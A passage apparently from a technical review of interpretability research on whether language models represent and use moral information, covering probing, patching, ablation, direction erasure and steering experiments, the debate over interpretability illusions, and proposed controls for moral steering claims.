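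The bottom row of the table compares two directions in the same model. The framing direction is the mass-mean direction from the condemning to the sympathetic texts. The judgment direction is the output matrix's row for "Yes" minus its row for "No". If the later layers changed nothing, a push along the framing direction would raise "Yes" relative to "No" in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. In the pretrained model, the cosine did not exceed about 0.05 at any of the 34 layers. In the tuned model, it stayed below 0.05 up to layer 22, rose to 0.31 at layer 25 and then fell.

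Konrad and colleagues stress that the tuned model's cosine at layer 25 is 8.4 times the pretrained model's. This ratio is fragile because the pretrained value is only twice the typical cosine between two random directions in a space of this size, which is about 0.02. The peak of 0.31, however, is far above chance.

### What the tuned model does with the framing

The interventions show fairly convincingly that the tuned model's verdict depends on information about the framing. In the patching experiment, Konrad and colleagues replaced the activation at the last token with the one from the other version of the same event, then measured how much of the natural difference in verdict between the two versions this reproduced. For the 83 events where that difference was at least 2 logits, inserting the condemning activation into the sympathetic run at layer 20 reproduced 89% of it, and the opposite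 swap reproduced 52%. For the 65 events with a difference of at least 4 logits, the figures were 79% and 23%.

One proposed explanation for the asymmetry is the model's tendency to condemn. Its average verdict was about −12 on the condemning texts, −8 on the abstract ones and only just above zero on the sympathetic ones, so a push towards condemnation is in the same direction as that tendency. Layers after 20 can still read the unpatched story from earlier tokens, which probably also contributes to the asymmetry.

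They then looked for the attention heads that carry the framing into the verdict. They scored each head by how far its output moved along the judgment direction between the condemning and the sympathetic version. The highest-scoring heads were concentrated in layers 23 and 24. Replacing the output of the top ten heads with its average over the dataset cut the shift by 59%, from 12.18 to 5.04. Doing the same to ten randomly chosen heads gave an average shift of 12.41.

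The last intervention erased directions from the activations. For each event, they subtracted the condemning activation from the sympathetic one, then found the four directions along which these differences varied most. The table gives the percentage by which the shift shrank when they erased various directions.

| Directions removed | Layer 20 | Layer 25 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment direction | 20% | 65% | 81% |
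| Four framing directions | 76% | 99% | 94% |
| Four framing directions, made perpendicular to the judgment direction | 82% | 82% | 52% |
| Four random directions (largest effect in 20 draws) | 23% | 5% | 29% |

At layer 20, the verdict depends on directions that are almost unrelated to the "Yes" and "No" rows of the output matrix, and later layers convert them into an answer. The paper doesn't mention testing the four directions on separate events, so the percentages may be somewhat too high, but the contrast with random directions is large.

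The layer 20 results also weaken the argument about the pretrained model. In the tuned model, patching and erasure at layer 20 changed the verdict a great deal, even though the cosine there was below 0.05, about as low as in the pretrained model. A model can therefore make heavy use of moral information at a layer where the cosine is near zero. The size of the cosine also doesn't predict the size of the shift. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a peak cosine of 0.25, not far below Gemma's, but its verdicts shifted by only 3.60.

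Ten instruction-tuned models, including this one, showed a clear positive shift. They came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and had between 2 and 32 billion parameters. Only this model was compared with its pretrained version, so the claim about what instruction tuning changes is based on one pair of models.

Several controls tested what the tuned model responds to. The framing direction aligned about four times as strongly with nine pairs of evaluative words, such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", as with neutral pairs like "cat" and "dog". Pleasant and unpleasant descriptions of food, music or weather produced a direction with a cosine of only 0.02 at layer 25, so the tuned model isn't simply turning any positive tone into "Yes" at that layer. Replacing names with labels such as "Servant H" reduced the shift on 40 events from 8.96 to 6.19, possibly because the names had helped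 the model recognize the stories.

The sympathetic version got the *less* favourable verdict in 17 events. In 15 of them, a wrongdoer defends a clear wrong in the first person. When Konrad and colleagues left out these 15, 98% of the remaining shifts were positive.

### Did the pretrained model ignore the framing?

The probe separates sympathetic from condemning texts, which is easier than recognising a moral property. In one event, a man destroys most of the world's population to save his own people. The sympathetic version is his defence, and the condemning version is told by a boy who dies in the attack. The texts differ in narrator, vocabulary and facts, so a classifier that only counts words might separate them too. Konrad and colleagues don't report such a baseline.

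The texts about Hodor have a further problem. The condemning version mostly blames the family, so a question about whether "these actions" are justified refers to different actions in the two versions. A careful reader might give different answers without being swayed by the framing.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, shows how to test whether a moral probe reads more than individual words. The texts were pairs such as "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother" and the same sentence with "humiliate" in place of "protect". The probe was trained on three types of pair and tested on a fourth, which shared almost none of its contrasting words with the other three. In the pretrained model OLMo-2 1B, the probe was 85% accurate, compared with 60% for a classifier that used only word counts. A pretrained model can thus represent moral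 content beyond single words. It is unknown whether Gemma's framing probe reads such content.

A more serious doubt is whether the pretrained model was answering the question. Such a model continues text, so it may follow a question with another question or more of the story. The difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits can be computed even if the model gives both words almost no probability, and Konrad and colleagues don't report how much it gave them. By contrast, Reblitz-Richardson's *Principled Under Pressure* treats a pretrained model as engaging with the options only if the answer letters receive at least 50% of the probability in total.

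*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) uses a threshold of 30% for the total probability a model puts on the answer words. The same pretrained Gemma-3-4B fell below it in a test about factual statements, putting about 18% on "True" and "False". Its answers still ranked a true statement above a false one about 72% of the time, across statements about a variety of facts. Low answer probability is therefore a reason to doubt the framing result, but it doesn't fully explain it.

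The compressed scale of a pretrained model's answers does not explain the small mean shift either. Judging by the confidence intervals, the shifts had a standard deviation across events of about 0.6 logits in the pretrained model and about 14 in the tuned one. The mean shift was only 0.06 standard deviations in the pretrained model, compared with 0.9 in the tuned one. The pretrained model's verdicts did vary between versions of an event, but they did not consistently favour the sympathetic version.

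Technical faults can also produce this pattern. Konrad and colleagues warn that a common way of loading Gemma-3 silently fills the output matrix with random numbers, which makes every alignment cosine look like noise. They used their own loader to avoid this, but it would still be reassuring to check that the pretrained model predicted ordinary text normally. A random output matrix would leave the probes working just as well, while the verdict would barely respond to framing.

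Konrad and colleagues state in their abstract that framing has "no causal effect" on the pretrained model's judgment, but they ran the patching, head ablation and subspace removal only on the tuned model. Rewriting a text is itself an intervention, so the lack of a shift in the pretrained model's answer is evidence that framing has no consistent overall effect on that answer. Framing could still act through two pathways that cancel each other out. The result also doesn't cover other outputs, and a pretrained model almost certainly uses a story's tone to predict how it continues.

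Their patching measure would hardly work on the pretrained model anyway, because it divides by the natural difference in the verdict. That difference must be at least 2 logits, and with a standard deviation of 0.6, few if any of the 100 events would qualify. One could instead report the change in raw logits, after showing that the model can answer simple yes-or-no questions about the same stories. A few solved examples at the start of the prompt might help it answer them.

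Reblitz-Richardson ran a causal test on a pretrained model, OLMo-3 7B, in an exploratory appendix to the paper on fragility. The test intervened on one layer at a time and measured the effect on morally relevant output. At the last checkpoint, a probe recovered moral content best at layer 10, but interventions had their largest effect at layer 0. Midway through training, these layers were 19 and 5. The mean effect grew from 0.01 before training to 7.95 at the end, so the output of a purely pretrained model can depend on moral wording.

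Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model stores moral information in the middle layers and uses it in early ones. This reading is weak. Many layers had almost perfect probe accuracy, so the "best" one changes from run to run, and the experiment had no control for whether the effect was specific to morality. An intervention at layer 0 also acts almost directly on the words, so a large effect there may only show that the output depends on whether the sentence contains "betrayed" or "greeted". Still, the distance between the best layer for probing and the best layer for intervention fits Billa's finding that probe accuracy is a poor guide to where to intervene.

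### Negated statements before and after further training

Laubrock's study offers better evidence that a variable can be decodable from a model without affecting its answer. It compares six pretrained models with their further-trained versions on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes at the last token decoded the truth of these statements almost perfectly in every model.

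The table shows how well the models' own answers separated true from false statements, measured by the sensitivity index d′. d′ is roughly the distance between the average answer scores of the two classes, in standard deviations. Zero means guessing, a negative value means the answers tend to be reversed, and 4.54 was the maximum the test could register.

| Model | Pretrained | After further training |
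|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The Gemma figures need the same caution as before, since the pretrained versions gave the two answer words little probability. OLMo 2 and Apertus did not have this problem. When Laubrock applied a probe trained on statements without negation to negated ones, it swapped true and false, as if it detected only whether the city is in the country. The pretrained models may have based their answers on that simpler variable and ignored "not".

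The steering results were consistent with this. Laubrock steered at the last token along the mass-mean direction between true and false negated statements. This changed the log-odds of the answer by 1.07 in the tuned version of OLMo 2 and 0.36 in the tuned version of Apertus, more than control directions did. In the pretrained versions, the effect was no larger than that of the controls. Those versions also made poor use of the variable in their normal answers, so both results fit the unused-variable explanation. Laubrock treats the steering only as a consistency check, because its effect largely reproduces the difference in answers between true and false statements.

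Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged negated statements perfectly after pretraining, so a model doesn't need instruction tuning to use what it represents. Further training can also make answers worse. On whether a German text was written by a person or an AI, the answers' d′ fell by 0.34 on average, although probes still decoded authorship well. (So did simple word counts, which means that the probes needn't have found anything deeper than style.)

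To find out what the training had changed, Laubrock patched activations from one version of a model into the other. If only the reading of the information had changed, the tuned model should still answer correctly when it receives the pretrained model's activations for the statement itself. The results differed between models:

- In OLMo 2, inserting the tuned model's activations at the statement's tokens at layer 12 gave the pretrained model 82% of the improvement. The pretrained model's later layers could read the information once the statement was represented differently.
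- In Apertus, the same kind of swap transferred at most 23%. Activations from the tokens *after* the statement transferred 96% at layer 10.
- In Gemma 3 4B, the tuned activations for the statement transferred at most 19%. But inserting the pretrained activations into the tuned model at layer 11 cut its d′ from 3.42 to 0.09.

Konrad and colleagues compared the same two models as in the last result, and conclude that instruction tuning changes how Gemma reads out the framing, not whether Gemma represents it. For negation, the tuned Gemma could barely use the pretrained model's representation of the statement, so tuning had probably changed that representation too. The swap might also have disrupted Gemma more generally, because the activations of its two versions differ more than those of OLMo 2 or Apertus. Repeating the swap with the sympathetic and condemning stories would test their conclusion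 directly.

A small amount of training can teach a model to use information that it already holds but doesn't use in its answers. Laubrock fine-tuned the pretrained OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a news text. The model's d′ on separate newspaper texts was 2.18, compared with −0.06 when the added labels were random. Probe accuracy hardly changed. On short chat messages, however, training with the correct labels made the answers worse than chance, because features that mark AI-written news don't mark AI-written chat.

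### When steering fails but erasure does damage

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, describes a case in which a model appears not to use information that a probe can decode, though erasing that information suggests otherwise. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each medical exam question ten times, reasoning step by step. Liu calls a wrong answer "overthinking" if the model got the same question right in at least six of the ten attempts. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy. The signal is real but weak, since always guessing the more common type would give 66.7%.

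Liu tried to correct the errors with 29 variants of steering on 1,273 test questions. The variants included mass-mean directions, the probe's weights, steering at several layers at once and subspaces of up to five dimensions. None reliably raised accuracy, and steering along a general direction from incorrect to correct answers lowered it by 12.1 points.

Something along the overthinking direction apparently contributes to correct answers, though the targeted pushes didn't reveal this. When Liu removed the mass-mean direction for overthinking from the activations at layer 16, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, with 177 answers newly wrong and 131 newly right. Removing ten random directions, one at a time, raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8.

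Steering can fail in this way because correcting an answer takes more than changing one coordinate. The direction may indicate that the reasoning has gone wrong, but the right answer is different for every question, so adding the same vector each time can't supply it. About 88% of the vector also coincides with the general difference between correct and incorrect answers, so steering with it may disrupt reasoning that the model needs. Liu's alternative explanation, that the direction itself is necessary for correct reasoning, fits the data equally well. In either case, the model uses something along the direction, even though steering doesn't produce the intended improvement.

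Net accuracy also obscured part of the effect, because it can stay almost constant while steering fixes some answers and breaks others. When Liu re-ran three of the steering conditions and kept the full text, between 38% and 56% of the answers changed. An experiment on moral verdicts that reported only the average rating could also miss changes that offset each other.

The erasure result has its own weaknesses. The drop is about 2.2 standard deviations from the average for the random directions, of which there were only ten. Erasing a related direction, adjusted for within-class covariance, lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Liu also set the coordinate along the direction to zero, whereas LEACE subtracts only deviations from the average activation. If the coordinate is normally far from zero, zeroing it shifts every activation, including those of correct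 answers, and some of the damage may come from that shift. Random directions control for this only if the activations are equally far from zero along them.

A drop in accuracy is therefore a fairly imprecise sign that a model uses a direction. For a moral verdict, the experimenter could measure whether the difference between two classes shrinks, as Konrad and colleagues did with framing. If Gemma uses a direction to represent malice, moving every text to the average along that direction should bring its ratings of the spiteful Tom and the worried Tom closer together.

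## Does successful steering show that the model's moral variable has been found?

When Wu and Shi pushed Gemma along the mass-mean direction for malice, Gemma rated Dr Bauer's wish to harm more highly. It is tempting to conclude that Gemma stores malice along that direction and uses it to rate people. But this follows only if four things are true:

1. The push changed malice and nothing else that affects the rating.
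2. The steered activations resemble those that real texts produce.
3. The push worked through the pathway that Gemma normally uses for malice.
4. The rating changed about as much as it would if the text described a more malicious person.

A vector can move a verdict without being the model's moral variable. Braun computed vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt, and the vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. They can't all be the one direction in which the model stores a behaviour, though each may contain part of it.

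### Vectors for rival ethical frameworks

Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, tested whether a moral vector affects only the concept it is named after. They compared Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows, with a rival theory, act utilitarianism, which judges an act by the welfare it produces. Both may forbid deceiving a friend, but for different reasons. If a vector controls Kantian reasoning in particular, a vector built the same way for utilitarianism should have a different effect.

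Xu and Sun used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, and built the vectors from 64 dilemmas in two public collections. A neutral instruction asked for a decision and the reasons for it. A framework instruction defined one of the theories and asked the model to apply it. They recorded the layer-20 activation at the last token of the prompt and subtracted the neutral activation from the framework one. They turned these differences into vectors in three ways, including the mass-mean direction and the weights of a logistic-regression probe. These two vectors had an average cosine of at least 0.97, so they barely differed, although the two methods usually give different directions.

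They then steered the models as they answered new dilemmas. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave each reply a score from 0 to 1 for Kantian reasoning (K) and another for utilitarian reasoning (U). With v_K and v_U as the two vectors, the main measure was

specificity = ½ [K(v_K) − K(v_U)] + ½ [U(v_U) − U(v_K)]

The measure is how much better each vector does on its own framework's score than the rival vector does. Xu and Sun set 1/12, or about 0.083, as the smallest useful value. The table gives results for the mass-mean vectors at the higher of the two main strengths, over 32 new dilemmas. The second column gives the same measure when an instruction names the framework, without steering.

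| Model | Instructions | Vectors | Upper bound for vectors (95%) | Pairs of identical replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 5% |
| OLMo | 0.90 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 8% |
| Qwen | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 33% |

The instructions separated the frameworks almost completely, but the vectors hardly did. Sometimes the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced the same reply word for word. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of these shared replies differed from the unsteered one, so both vectors had changed the text in the same way. In Qwen, most of them were identical to the unsteered reply.

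This is because the two vectors are nearly parallel, with average cosines of 0.85 to 0.90. They can be written as v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d, where s is what they share. If both have length 1 and their cosine is 0.9, d has a length of √((1 − 0.9)/2), or about 0.22, and accounts for only 5% of each vector's squared length. The shared part resembles the vector for an instruction to apply an ethical framework without naming one. An instruction to apply a particular framework differs from a neutral one both in asking for a framework and in saying which, and the vectors mostly capture the first difference.

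The label "Kantian" therefore describes the instruction that Xu and Sun used to build the vector, and is little guide to what the vector does. The usual baselines would not have revealed this. In early tests, three vectors raised their own framework's score by more than random vectors did, but their specificity was close to zero.

The vectors may have looked interchangeable only because they had little effect. The steering strength was at most half the average difference between the framework and neutral activations, and none of the vectors raised its own framework's score by a useful amount on the new dilemmas. Xu and Sun therefore also steered by the full difference and by twice that. Specificity was 0.02 to 0.03 at the full difference and 0.05 to 0.14 at twice the difference. The 0.14 came from OLMo, whose replies had lost too much quality at that strength. Vectors built from instructions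 that named a framework without defining it reached 0.12 in OLMo at the full difference. In these two OLMo results, both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, and the Kantian one lowered it further.

Xu and Sun repeated the test with optimistic and pessimistic tones to check whether any vector could pass it. The tone vectors had much lower cosines, 0.2 to 0.5, and their specificity at double length was between 0.22 and 0.28.

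The scores are less certain. A second evaluator, Claude Opus 4.6, put the vectors in the same classes, but its Kantian scores correlated with the first evaluator's at only 0.22 to 0.34. No people graded the replies. The scores also measure the reasoning a reply expresses rather than its verdict, so the vectors could still affect verdicts differently.

The result applies less directly to Eugenie Shi's framing direction in Qwen. That direction separates rule questions from consequence questions, so whatever the two framings share should mostly cancel out, which makes the direction more like d. In Xu and Sun's models, pushing along d at its natural length had about a tenth of the instructions' effect, no more than pushing along a random direction. At four times that length, it had 19% to 43% of the effect, compared with at most 13% for a random direction. A vector for the difference between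 two frameworks can therefore steer a model, but it needs a strong push.

### Activations that no text produces

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that a prompt could produce. A model accepts only finitely many prompts, so its natural activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one has essentially no chance of landing exactly on another. The proof also covers mass-mean vectors.

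The theorem rules out an exact match between steered and natural activations, but a steered activation could still be so close to a natural one that the later layers treat the two alike. How much the theorem weakens the evidence from steering depends on how far steering moves the activations and how the network responds.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common intervention methods, including one that patches along a mean difference, moved activations away from their natural distribution even where the model's answers changed as intended. They call such a shift harmless if the later layers don't respond to it, and harmful if it activates a normally inactive pathway or changes behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure. For example, a push that raises a rating for malice might also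 make the model refuse harmless requests, which an experiment that collects only ratings would miss.

If a model represents a quantity along a curve, even a moderate push in a straight line can move its activations outside their normal range. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes steering a model's number predictions in a straight line from activations for predictions centred on 300 towards those for 700. When the average prediction reached 500, the predictions were spread too widely. Following the curve through the activations for intermediate averages kept the spread close to normal. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result for questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. If degrees of malice also lie along a curve, a push halfway from kindness to cruelty may not correspond to mild spite.

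### A direction that opens a new pathway

A vector can also produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion.

Suppose part of a model has two coordinates. The first is 1 for malicious texts and 0 for kind ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every text, but if it changed, later layers would add twice its value to the malice rating. The model normally computes the rating by another route, which rates malicious texts one point higher.

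We can now use the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 and give the kind text the malicious text's coordinate along v, as Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) does. That coordinate is 1/√2 for the malicious activation (1, 0) and 0 for the kind activation (0, 0), so the kind activation becomes (1/√2) v = (0.5, 0.5). The rating rises by 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the natural difference.

| Swapped from the malicious text | Kind activation becomes | Change in rating |
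|---|---|---|
| Coordinate along v | (0.5, 0.5) | +1 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | 0 |

The swap works because v mixes a coordinate that tracks malice with one that can affect the rating. Neither does both.

Makelov and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. The model is given a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something over, and it has to name Mary as the recipient. To do this, it relies on a signal about which of the two names came first. They used DAS to find one direction for this signal in the residual stream after layer 8 and another inside layer 8's MLP, a block that processes each token position separately. At least three quarters of the MLP's 3,072 internal dimensions have no effect on its output. The table shows how much each swap reduced the log-odds advantage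 of the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| Place | DAS direction | DAS direction without its unread part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The residual-stream direction passed both checks, with "unread" here meaning unread by the three attention heads that mainly select the name. The MLP direction failed both. Removing the part of it that can't influence anything took away most of its effect, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly favoured the correct name. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, so such a direction need not reflect anything the MLP has learned.

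### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these cases as ordinary examples of how networks spread information over many coordinates.

Their main argument is that a correct direction can fail the test, and they show this with a small network from Makelov and colleagues' own paper. The network turns an input x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and computes its output with the weights (0, 2, 1). The third coordinate carries the signal, as Makelov and colleagues agree. But removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that doesn't affect the output leaves the direction with only 20% of its effect.

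Wu, Geiger and colleagues also think the 46.7% figure exaggerates what happened in GPT-2. The swap changed only 4.2% of the answers, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure.

The first argument is sound, so removing the unread part can't settle the matter alone. It isn't enough to defend the MLP direction, though, because swapping the whole MLP activation didn't help either. The reply's own measurements also showed hardly any information about name order in the MLP. The two sides therefore largely agree about this MLP but disagree about what to call the direction. The MLP could still contain two real signals that cancel out when the whole activation is swapped, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because it would have to happen in a great many layers.

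### When a mass-mean direction has the same problem

A mass-mean direction is less likely to mislead in this way, because it contains only coordinates whose averages differ between the classes. In the two-coordinate example it is (1, 0), and adding it doesn't change the rating. DAS found the misleading direction in GPT-2 because it searches for any direction that changes the answer.

Steering can change the model's rating without acting on a moral variable if the texts used to find the direction are confounded. Suppose one coordinate tracks motive but no later layer uses it, while a second tracks harsh wording and does affect the rating. If the malicious texts also use harsher words, the mass-mean direction includes both coordinates, and steering along it changes the rating through the wording coordinate. In a test story whose versions differ only in motive, that coordinate is constant, so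 steering activates a pathway that was inactive there.

With few texts, the class averages can also differ by chance along an inactive coordinate, and strong steering amplifies this error. An experimenter who tries many layers and strengths and reports whichever moves the verdict most is also selecting for an effect on the answer.

Most moral experiments steer the residual stream, which somewhat reduces the risk that successful steering is misleading. Everything the network has computed at a token position passes through the residual stream, and Makelov and colleagues found no part of it in GPT-2 that all later components ignore.

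### Steering without decodability

A vector can also steer a model towards an answer that one can't decode from its activations. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as naming a country's capital. Each vector is the mean activation on prompts with worked examples minus the mean on prompts without them. Nadaf added these vectors to the models' activations on prompts without examples, for 12 tasks in six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

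Nadaf tested decodability by applying the output matrix to the activations of unsteered runs at every layer, as in the logit lens. A task counted as decodable if the correct next token was among the ten most likely in more than 10% of cases at some layer. It counted as steerable if steering produced more than 10% correct answers. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 10 were steerable but not decodable, and only 3 were decodable but not steerable. For capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering at layer 4 reached 88% accuracy, while decoding with the output matrix recovered at most 5.6% of the answers.

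Some of this gap probably comes from the scoring. The 5.6% figure is from layer 32, the last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's own output, so unsteered Llama rarely ranked the right token among its top ten. The scoring was more lenient for the steered model in one respect, because it got credit if the answer appeared anywhere in its first five tokens.

The output matrix is also a limited decoder. When Nadaf trained a small neural network to read the answers instead, it succeeded in 5 of the 10 cases. In the other 5, no decoder recovered the answer. Nadaf tested whether the *answer*, such as Paris, could be decoded and did not train a probe for the task itself, so the result isn't the exact reverse of a moral probe that decodes but doesn't steer.

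A plausible explanation is that function vectors change which computation the model performs. They usually worked best in early layers, and the output matrix mapped even those with over 90% accuracy to meaningless tokens. This also limits Billa's finding that the output matrix predicts where steering works. A moral vector could similarly make a model start judging a story without containing a judgment or any information about malice. Successful steering therefore doesn't prove that this information was already in the activations.

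### The size of a real change

A steering effect of the natural size is by itself weak evidence that the model's moral variable has been found. The swap in the two-coordinate example produced such an effect through the wrong pathway, and a confounded mass-mean vector can do the same.

A weaker effect from steering than from a real change in the text doesn't refute a direction either, because the text change affects many token positions. Xu and Sun took a prompt with a neutral instruction and replaced the activation at its last token, at every layer, with the one the framework instruction would have produced. The model's next-token probabilities then matched those it gave with the framework instruction. But its full reply showed at most a tenth of that instruction's effect, since later tokens could still attend to the neutral instruction. This is another reason to compare a vector with a full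 swap at the same place, as well as with the real text change.

### Controls for a moral steering claim

Five controls would catch most of these errors.

| Control | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Random directions of equal length | Any push of that size would have moved the verdict |
| A rival concept's vector, built the same way | The effect comes from something the two concepts share |
| Unrelated questions | The vector favours "Yes" or high numbers, or damages the model |
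| A dose-response curve | The effect appears only at one chosen strength, or only when the model is breaking down |
| A real change in the text | The vector moves the verdict by the wrong amount, or moves answers that should stay the same |

Random directions are not always neutral controls. In Xu and Sun's models, they lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one, so a vector could seem to favour Kantian reasoning just by disturbing the model. Random directions can also be too weak a control, as in Gemma, where they nearly stopped the model from answering. A stricter control would shuffle the labels of the training texts, recompute the mass-mean direction and scale it to the same length. The resulting vector would have no consistent meaning but would mostly follow directions in which real activations vary.

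The rival vector should represent the most plausible alternative explanation. For malice, that could be harsh wording, a bad outcome or a generally unfavourable impression of the person. Wu and Shi's mass-mean vectors often shifted good or bad motives together, and a rival vector for general unpleasantness would test whether malice has an effect beyond that.

Unrelated questions should include some whose correct answer is "Yes" and some whose correct answer is "No", and the experimenter should also collect free text.

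For the dose-response curve, the experimenter should steer in both directions and record output quality at each strength. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that activations become less valid the further steering moves them from their normal range. A shift in verdicts is more convincing if it begins while the output is still normal and reverses when the steering does than if it appears just before the model breaks down.

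Comparing steering with a real change to the story is most informative when it covers several answers. If Tom reports the dog out of spite instead of worry, the model should rate his wish to harm higher and his concern for the dog lower. It should also predict that he will be less friendly to the tenant later, while its answers about the lease stay the same. Steering with a vector for malice should reproduce all of these results, with each answer changing by roughly the right amount. A vector for harsh wording or high ratings could match one of them by accident, but is much less likely to match them all.
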